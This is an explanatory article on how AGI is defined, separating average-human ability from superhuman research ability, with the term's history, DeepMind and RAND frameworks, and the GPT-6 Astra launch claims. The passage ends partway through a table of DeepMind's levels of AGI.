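# Artificial general intelligence as average human ability, and the separate question of superhuman research

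## What the two questions are and where the term AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with a broad range of mental abilities, as opposed to AI that does a single job. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Most often the term means a machine that can do most mental tasks as well as an ordinary person. Some people also use it for a machine that makes scientific discoveries or outdoes the best human researchers. These are separate accomplishments that require separate evidence. A single AI system meets the *average-human standard* if it does a broad range of mental tasks at least as well as a typical person. The *research standard* covers whether an AI produces new, correct and significant research results, and how its output compares with that of the best human researchers.

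A claim from September 2026 conflates the two questions. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman said he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) discusses alongside the launch in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The definition doesn't specify which humans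 the systems must outperform or whether the work includes research.

The launch material includes examples that fit either reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills out online forms, updates customer records and organizes calendars. In a video demonstration that Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. The same OpenAI post also presents two new results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 240 apart, and in one of the new results Astra helped lower that figure to 186.

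Most adults could do a good part of the office work, given time, but hardly anyone alive could have improved the bound on primes. Even if the model can prove a theorem about primes, it may not be able to keep someone's calendar straight for a month, and doing that without a mistake would be no evidence that it can do mathematics.

### The origin of the term

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about weapons. He named it and molecular manufacturing as technologies that might arrive in the first decades of the twenty-first century and upset the balance between armed states. He imagined AI that could run a whole military production system, and he expected wage labor to "evaporate" as an organizing principle of the world economy. His argument depended on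 machines being able to take over human work on a large scale.

The field got the term separately, from a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing in about 2002. The provisional title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that he emailed friends for suggestions and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel felt the new name lacked pizazz but used it, and the book came out in 2005. He learned of Gubrud only some years later.

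"Narrow AI", in contrast to AGI, is a system that does one kind of task. The standard example at the time was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" became popular among researchers who thought their colleagues were spending too much effort on single tasks such as games and had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research then, remembers "AGI" as a pejorative because it implied that everybody outside the AGI camp was wasting their time. She points out that some of the narrow projects later helped advance the field.

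Demis Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, was an undergraduate when Deep Blue played Kasparov. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he says Kasparov impressed him more than the machine did, because the same brain that could compete with a supercomputer at chess could also speak five languages and drive a car. This is the original idea of generality, which doesn't depend on being the best at anything.

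The early proposals for recognizing AGI fit this picture. MIRI's 2013 post *What is AGI?* lists four: passing for human in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree, and doing the jobs that people are paid to do. An ordinary person could manage the first two, and many people manage the third. None of the four requires a scientific discovery, except insofar as research is itself a job. According to the same post, Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor, and the mathematician I. J. Good still thought in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would be very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". Both took a feat that only gifted people can perform as a sign of all the other abilities gifted people have. That inference failed completely for chess.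 It may work better when a model that also writes contracts proves a theorem, but someone would have to test the model's other abilities to show that.

### DeepMind's definitions and Legg's scale

Google DeepMind currently distinguishes AGI from artificial superintelligence (ASI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human being, specifically one that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Half of people do better than the median and half do worse. The paper uses "ASI" for a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, and it requires the system to outperform large groups of experts as well as individuals. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, are superhuman in one domain each,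 so neither is an ASI. A system can also outdo every human at something and still fall short of AGI, because it lacks the breadth. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, since current models are.

Genewein and colleagues have a theoretical reason for not drawing sharp boundaries around AGI and ASI. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who both co-wrote the report, earlier proposed a universal measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score. It is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler tasks, meaning those that a shorter program can describe. Nobody can calculate the score exactly. But if intelligence lies on one continuous scale, then AGI and ASI are two regions of it a long way apart, and it matters little precisely where each begins. That is enough for Genewein and colleagues, who want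 to discuss how AI might get from AGI to ASI. It is less help to someone judging a particular system, because a system can raise its average by taking on more kinds of task or by getting better at those it already does, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Legg has described a scale with one more stage, in an interview summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. It begins with *minimal AGI*, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Next comes *full AGI*, which covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. ASI lies beyond that. Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. To decide whether a system qualifies, he would test it on all the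 typical human tasks, then give teams of people months and full access to its inner details to look for a weak point, and the system would pass if they found none.

Minimal AGI is close to the average-human standard and to what DeepMind's report means by AGI without qualification. Only full AGI includes the ability to produce new scientific theories. The report has no separate name for that stage, though it notes that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall somewhere between its AGI and its ASI.

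The scale places typical tasks before exceptional ones. People mostly develop in that order, but an AI doesn't have to. A model that contributes to new mathematics but still has weak points in everyday tasks would have some of the abilities required for full AGI, yet by Legg's test it would have reached neither minimal nor full AGI.

### Definitions that put discovery inside AGI

Some researchers reject the separation. Hassabis, for example, defines AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can, a definition he says he has held for his whole career. He repeated it in February 2026 at the Indian Institute of Science (transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He argues that the human brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible, so a general intelligence should be able to do whatever the brain's architecture can do. That includes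 discovering general relativity, because Einstein did it with a human brain.

Hassabis has proposed a test that The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* calls the "Einstein Test". Developers would train an AI only on material from about 1911 or earlier and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The cutoff keeps the AI from reciting the theory, as a present-day model can because it was trained on thousands of explanations of it. The judges would already know what a correct answer looks like, which is rarely true of research. In February, Hassabis thought systems able to pass were still a few years off.

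Hassabis's definition and the average-human standard use the word "human" differently. Hassabis means whatever any human mind has achieved, while the average-human standard refers to a typical person. A typical person, or even a typical physics lecturer, would fail the Einstein Test, so if failing it showed a lack of general intelligence, almost nobody would have any. Hassabis can consistently reply that he is describing what the human brain is capable of as a type, and that one person's failure is little evidence about the type. But his definition makes AGI much rarer than the term suggests to most people who hear it.

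A system that knew only physics and mathematics might also pass the test, yet be unable to plan a week's meals. When Hassabis spells out his definition, he requires continual learning, long-term planning and consistent performance across the board in addition to passing the test. He said that the systems of early 2026 lacked these abilities.

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University finds definitions based on human-level performance intuitive, "but anthropocentric and hard to quantify." He prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which accounts for how much data and energy a system needs to learn something. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some that it can't. An AGI is then a system that adapts at least as generally as a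 human scientist does, and Bennett calls it an "artificial scientist". It would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance exploring to gain knowledge with acting to benefit from it.

No single achievement would satisfy this definition. A modest experimentalist who learns quickly from few examples would do better on Bennett's terms than a program that solved one famous problem using enormous amounts of data and electricity. His ordering also cannot rank a person against a model when each can do some tasks that the other cannot, because neither set of tasks contains the other.

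Keeping the two standards apart is therefore a choice about how to use words, and the facts about AI do not require it. In practice, separating them loses nothing, because anyone who agrees with Hassabis or Bennett can still ask for both, along with whatever else their definitions contain. Someone who uses a combined definition and hears that a system has "reached AGI" cannot tell which part of the definition the evidence was for.

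### Breadth and level

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can attempt, and level is how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes level as a second dimension, independent of generality. Musser's examples are pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (AI that learns by predicting the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general.

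Disputes about whether AGI has arrived are often about which dimension counts, breadth or level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that AGI came with language, because someone can ask a language model to do an open-ended set of things. He made this claim about breadth in 2023. Goertzel objects to the level of ability. He says in the same article that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. The two men could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree on whether to call it AGI.

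Discovery requires a high level of ability at one kind of task, answering questions that nobody has answered yet. A system could have both this ability and breadth, either one alone, or neither.

| | Makes discoveries | Makes none |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold | A pocket calculator |
| **Broad** | GPT-6 Astra | The first large language models |

The calculator belongs where it is in the table because superhuman performance is not the same as discovery. It multiplies faster than any person, but everyone already knew how to multiply. AlphaFold is the strongest example of a narrow system with real scientific output. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis says that fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 protein structures, and that AlphaFold then predicted about 200 million, each in seconds. However, AlphaFold could not have chosen the problem.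 Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since he was a student, and at IISc he said that asking the right question and forming one's own hypothesis take "taste", which he considers probably the hardest thing in science for a machine to imitate. The table can't show how much of a discovery belongs to the AI when people picked the question, so the research standard has to address that.

Astra is in the "broad" row because it attempts a wide range of work, and in the "discoveries" column because of its part in the results on primes. Being in that row doesn't mean it meets the average-human standard, which also requires a system to be at least as good as a typical person over the whole range. The first language models had the breadth but plainly fell below that level. An ordinary adult meets the standard by definition, yet would be in the same cell of the table as those models.

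### Terms for reading test results

*Jaggedness* is unevenness of ability, where a system beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy. At IISc, Hassabis gave the example of systems that can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still fail on fairly simple problems phrased in a certain way. MIRI observes that an individual person also does most things badly or passably and excels at only a handful. Machines are odd because their weak spots can be so close to their strengths, as if a chess grandmaster could not count the pieces on the board. Jaggedness is the main reason a result on one standard is a poor guide to the other.

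A *human baseline* is the group of people whose measured performance an AI is compared with. In a headline about test scores, "human" can mean crowd workers, university students or specialists with doctorates, and the same score may be above one group and well below another. Sometimes the baseline measures something other than correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments that it must work out for itself, level by level. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says in OpenAI's launch post that Astra beat the foundation's baseline for human "action-efficiency" on 96% of levels. That figure measures how efficiently the model acted and is separate from its overall score.

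A *harness* is the software around a model in a test, which sets its tools, its memory and how it acts. A test score measures the model and the harness together. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and 30.2% for a rival, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but a footnote explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed to match real-world use better. Franzen points out that other models may have run in other configurations, so the two scores are not a direct comparison of the models. In August 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA had reported 100% on the benchmark's public set of 25 environments, with a system that it had designed to surround a model. Bennett argues that the success of any AI depends on its software, the hardware that runs it and the environment that decides what counts as success, so claims about the whole based on the software alone are pointless. This makes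 it hard to say what counts as "one AI system" under the average-human standard. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, and denied it general intelligence because it would not necessarily carry over what it learned in one domain to another. A language model that calls on specialized tools is less of a bundle, but a tester still has to say which tools were part of the system.

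A *formal proof* has every step written out so that a program such as Lean can check it. An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument in prose and symbols that leaves some steps out, and expert readers can take months to fill them in. If Lean accepts a formal proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, and decide whether the theorem is new and whether it matters.

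## Why some researchers avoid the term, and what they say instead

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks it is time to stop talking about AGI. In a 2026 essay she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" because the word covers many related ideas without picking out any one of them. Fuzziness alone doesn't bother her, since love and justice are fuzzy too. A fuzzy word works as long as the listener can tell roughly which direction the speaker is pointing in, and in the early 2000s "AGI" did that well enough. AI at the time filtered spam or recognized zip codes, so AGI by anyone's definition was a long way off in the same direction.

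Toner blames the disagreement over AGI on jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities. The best systems have gone past some people's definitions while falling well short of others'. Had AI improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have had to choose among them. Serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people still put it a decade or more away. Today, "AGI" may mean OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with access to tools, an AI that could run civilization without people, or a machine that works exactly as a brain does, consciousness included.

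Forecasts give an idea of how much definitions of AGI differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but put the full automation of labor in 2116. People loosely call both milestones AGI, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart, partly because full automation also requires businesses to put the AI to work.

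Even the narrower term "high-level machine intelligence" is used inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, define it in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task. A later chapter defines it as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is far easier.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers this kind of complaint by comparing AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. "The Bay Area" is specific enough for a driver leaving New York. Near the coast, the driver needs to know whether to head for San Francisco or San Jose, but the Bay Area is still a real place. Toner could accept nearly all of this, since she agrees that the word used to be helpful. But the comparison understates the problem. A driver who ends up in the wrong Bay Area city has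 lost an hour or so, whereas the different definitions of AGI may be met decades apart, and a system could satisfy one without being on the way to another.

Dropping the term would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that even forecasters who share a definition, an employer, a professional background and a body of evidence can reach very different conclusions.

### RAND's eight concepts

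Sarma and colleagues list eight concepts that people have in mind when they forecast AGI. Each involves a different task, and what the AI is compared with varies just as much.

| Concept | What the AI must do | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic task completion** | Most economically valuable work | "Human level", with no group named |
| **High-level machine intelligence** | Most human professions | A typical human |
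| **Top-human-expert-dominating AI** | Virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | The best human professionals |
| **Cognitive capability equivalence** | Tasks from each core area of cognition | A well-educated adult |
| **Autonomous goal-pursuit** | Form complex goals and pursue them without instructions on method | None |
| **Recursive self-improvement** | All or nearly all of the work of developing AI | The pace of AI progress without it |
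| **Scientific research automation** | New research, from hypothesis to experiment | Human experts |
| **Transformative AI** | Cause very large economic or social change | The agricultural or industrial revolution |

High-level machine intelligence, as defined in the table, is closest to the average-human standard. Cognitive capability equivalence is a similar but higher standard, because it compares machines with a well-educated adult, who knows more than a typical one. Scientific research automation is closest to the research standard, but it covers the whole research process, so a model that proved a theorem someone else had chosen would have done only part of it.

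Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy rather than by an ability, and that effect depends on what people do with a system and can take a long time. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into ordinary products and from its measurable effects on society. After American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains took two to four decades to appear. AI may spread faster, since software needs no rewiring and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

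One response to a list like this is to choose one concept and measure it. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors did that for cognitive capability equivalence with their AGI score, which Sarma and colleagues report as 27 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-5. Anyone who thinks the definition is wrong can see what they are disagreeing with. Websites where people forecast AGI also need exact criteria, to decide who was right. Sarma and colleagues point out that criteria a website can check describe something narrower and easier to achieve than most people's idea of AGI, which probably makes the forecast dates too early.

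A measurable definition of AGI also leaves open whether what it measures should be called AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that a high benchmark score can show that a system performs well on that benchmark, but can't by itself show that the system belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence. She thinks AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Her criticism of the term seems right, but it is no reason to stop measuring. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do what a typical adult does can look at the scores without using the term "AGI".

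### Whether human intelligence is general

Another objection is that "general" was the wrong word from the start. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is itself specialized. In their view, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing, and people mistake these skills for general ability because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

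Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

Hassabis objected, with Elon Musk's support, that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general in the same sense as a computer, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

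The share of possible tasks that people can master really is tiny. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on ten yes-or-no facts must assign an answer to each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of those facts, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits. But almost all of these rules have no pattern and can be learned only by memorizing them. Nobody minds being unable to master them, so they are weak evidence that people's abilities are narrow. Chess is better evidence, because it has plenty of structure, people care about it, and machines are still better at it than people are.

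Goldfeder and colleagues then test existing definitions of AGI. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent with its own claim to generality, and possible to assess. Legg and Hutter's measure fails on feasibility because no system with finite resources could do well at every computable task. They reject Hassabis's and Hendrycks's definitions as inconsistent because both call human abilities general. They list the wording of OpenAI's charter twice in their table, under different sources, and reject it once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess. The charge of inconsistency applies more to the name "AGI" than to the average-human test, which compares a system with a typical person and doesn't require that person's abilities to be general.

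Some researchers propose the term *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead of AGI. An AI has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. These researchers would measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks, not by the skills it starts with. The system doesn't have to be good at everything at once, because they doubt that one system will ever be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

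Timing a system on new tasks has an advantage over a checklist, because no checklist can cover every skill and a developer can train a system for the items on it. But someone still has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human tasks to useful ones and leave "useful" undefined, so their proposal has some of the difficulty they find in the charter. It is also very demanding, since a system that could learn any job as well as a competent adult, but no better, would not qualify even though it would change the world.

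They are also skeptical that today's language models can reach that goal. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and LeCun has argued that the errors compound. If each token has a chance *e* of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one fatal mistake per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes. That assumption was already doubtful in 2025, when the testing organization METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, since a model that never recovered from an error would hardly get through five minutes of such work.

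### Cleverness without intelligence

The mathematician Terence Tao proposed another replacement in December 2025. He doubted that the tools of the time could achieve "genuine" artificial general intelligence, but thought that *artificial general cleverness* was becoming a reality. He defined this as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by fairly ad hoc means. The AI might use brute force, chance, or a trick from its training data. It will often be wrong, but it can succeed at a growing range of tasks, especially if strict checks filter out the bad answers.

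Tao compares the effect to a magic trick, which can lose its charm once someone explains it. Cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people, but he thinks they are much less closely linked in AI, because developers often optimize it for cleverness.

His distinction helps explain why a model might do well on one standard and badly on the other. A mathematician can discard a hundred bad proofs and keep the good one, whether the model found it by insight or luck. A person who asks an assistant to book a flight usually can't discard its mistakes this way, and one bad booking in a hundred is a real nuisance. A clever model whose work is checked can therefore meet much of the research standard, at least in mathematics, but the average-human standard also requires ordinary reliability.

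The "true intelligence" that Tao finds missing is harder to define. He identifies it partly by how the system gets its answers, but people also use tricks they have seen before. He was writing before the mathematical results of 2026, so his doubt about the tools of the time is weak evidence about Astra. The distinction still applies to later models, since one could find much harder proofs and remain unreliable when nobody checks its work.

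### AGI as a goal for the field

Some critics are less concerned with whether AGI has arrived than with how the term affects research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. The first is the illusion of consensus, in which researchers assume they share a goal because they use the same word. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider that a defect. They want researchers to treat disagreement about AGI the same way, as a sign that people value different things, and to argue about those values openly.

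The trap they call "supercharging bad science" matters most for judging a claim. An experiment should begin with a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. If the hypothesis is that a model is a step toward AGI, and nobody has defined AGI, almost any good result will seem to support it. They add that "generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning. It can refer, for example, to the variety of tasks a system performs, whether it can be trained for any task, or whether it copes with data it hasn't seen. Researchers often claim generality in their papers without saying which meaning they intend.

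Other traps concern how a field chooses its goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that money and luck can make a goal popular even when it has little scientific or social merit, and they give OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work as an example. They have similar doubts about benchmarks. They feared that the ARC series, which its creators meant as a corrective to the usual chase for high scores, would become one more score to chase. In September 2026 Brockman announced on social media that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated", and Information Age reports that he boasted of Astra's score while making his case for an AGI era. The ARC Prize Foundation called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

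Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, more of them, and a wider range of people choosing them. This pluralism is a good argument against making AGI the only goal, but not against letting anyone pursue it. As they point out, most of the field neglected deep learning, the approach behind today's language models, for decades and for reasons that turned out to be misguided. To avoid repeating that mistake, the field should let some people pursue unfashionable goals, and general intelligence was one of those in the early 2000s.

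In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the people who offer them. They write that the promise of AGI attracts private and public money and helps to justify leaving AI companies unregulated. They also say this promise makes a program that is good at one thing, predicting words, seem able to run social services or do science on its own.

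The part about science now looks weak, because a program that predicts words has since helped to improve a bound on prime numbers. The part about incentives has held up better. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. OpenAI's contract with its largest investor once gave it a much more direct motive.

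### The Microsoft clause

Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and received a license to its technology in return. The license covered only what OpenAI made before it reached AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when that was. Declaring AGI would therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced systems. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, so a lot of money depended on having a definition that neither side could reinterpret. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which the two companies defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

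An accountant could apply that test, unlike most definitions of AGI, but it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow program might pass by designing a few very successful drugs, while a system as capable as a typical adult in every respect might fail because its competitors were cheaper.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models made after AGI. They later revised the deal again, and Microsoft got rid of what Siegler calls "The Clause". By September 2026 Brockman could tell reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. That removed the strongest commercial reason to doubt him, but it also let him say AGI had arrived without anyone having to prove it.

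### What the laboratories say

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term wasn't useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). Windows Central reports that he also said of AGI on a podcast that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter does define it.

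On 1 September 2026, in the first episode of the podcast Sources, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". According to Information Age, he also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. Two days later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that The Washington Post quoted him as saying "I think we're there". In August, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had argued that society may have crossed into an AGI era without fully recognizing it, in a conversation published as *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026).

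Brockman, the company's president, and Altman, its chief executive, also had different achievements in mind when they used "AGI" about the same model within a few days of each other. Brockman thought the AGI era could begin with computer use, meaning a model's ability to work a computer as an office worker does, according to Fortune (2026). He told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. Filling out forms at superhuman speed is evidence about the average-human standard. Altman told customers at a preview of Astra that he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Inventions of that kind would be evidence about the research standard.

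OpenAI's written definitions don't settle which of them is right. Besides the definition in its charter, the company has described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans that means, what the AI must do better than they do, and which tools it may use. The charter is more specific, since it at least mentions work. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch.

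Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. The phrase is as vague as "AGI", but his definition is clearer than most about whom the AI must outperform. It requires both breadth and research ability at a level no human has reached, since a laureate in chemistry is usually an amateur in most other subjects. A model could be far more useful than any human assistant, or produce a prize-worthy result in one field, and still not be powerful AI. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which the scientist Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2016 and Sarma and colleagues include under scientific research automation, requires only discoveries worthy of the prize. That is easier to judge than whether an AI is smarter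 than a laureate, because people can examine a discovery directly.

Altman now says that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. Toner considers "superintelligence" just as fuzzy a term as AGI, but finds it useful for now because superintelligence is still far enough away for the word to indicate a direction. She also cites a complaint from Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and mean very different things to different readers. Toner recommends that people who expect AI to transform the world describe an event anyone could recognize, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year.

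### Matching the term to the decision

Vague terms do the most harm when someone has to act on them. Sarma and colleagues report that in planning exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. Toner suggests that anyone who expects AI to change everything at some point should name the milestone and explain why it would have that effect. Her examples include AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status, which would change how people ought to treat it. Neither the average-human standard nor the research standard addresses moral status. Her other milestones concern jobs, the pace of AI and human control.

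For jobs, the ability to watch is adaptability. When a machine takes over one kind of work, people can usually move to another, including work that didn't exist before. Toner worries that an AI as adaptable as a person could learn the new work too, making job losses massive and permanent. A long list of tasks that AI can already do is weak evidence of such adaptability, because the tasks that matter are the ones nobody has trained it for. Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, how quickly a system learns something new, is much more relevant. ARC-AGI-3 is also useful up to a point, though Walsh says that it tests only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency". Sarma and colleagues think labor and education policy can follow what happens in the economy, which would give governments more warning than they can count on for safety policy.

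Automated AI research is the milestone that matters for the pace of AI itself. If AI systems did most of the work of building better AI systems, each generation could speed up the next. OpenAI says Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models, Fried reports. People still ran the project, so it was still some way from full automation. Sarma and colleagues suggest, as a rough trigger, that planners should stop relying on scenarios in which progress takes decades if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The laboratories are best placed to measure how much of the research is automated, but none wants to be the first to publish the figures.

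An AI wouldn't have to match a typical adult at everything to do AI research. Matching one wouldn't be enough either, because a typical adult can't do AI research. So a company's claim to have reached AGI is a poor guide to whether AI progress is about to speed up.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that calls for stronger precautions when a model acquires a specific dangerous ability, whether or not the model is considered AGI. One threshold in Anthropic's framework is the ability to do AI research autonomously. OpenAI, for example, slowed the release of Astra for more safety testing after concluding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then limited the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of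 trusted testers. Brockman's announcement of the AGI era did not affect who could use the model.

On the question of human control, Toner points to self-sufficiency, meaning AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else. People have some leverage over AI as long as it depends on them to run power stations and chip factories. Self-sufficiency would require mining, construction and repair as well as thinking, and most definitions of AGI leave out physical work. An AI could do every office job and win a Nobel Prize while still needing people to maintain its power supply.

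## How to define and score average human performance

Anyone testing whether an AI does as well as an average person has to decide which people to compare it with, which tasks to set, how to combine the scores, and what counts as part of the system. Each of these decisions can change the result. For example, researchers have put OpenAI's GPT-5 at both 57 percent and 24 percent of the way to AGI by combining nearly the same ten scores in different ways.

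### The comparison group

The simplest reference point is the median adult, which Genewein and colleagues use in their definition of AGI. They equate median human performance with "Competent AGI", a term from Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI scale. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on that scale by the minimum performance it achieves over most tasks.

| Level | Performance required on most tasks |
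|---|---|
| **1. Emerging** | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| **2. Competent** | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| **3. Expert** | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| **4. Exceptional** (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| **5. Superhuman** | Better than every human |

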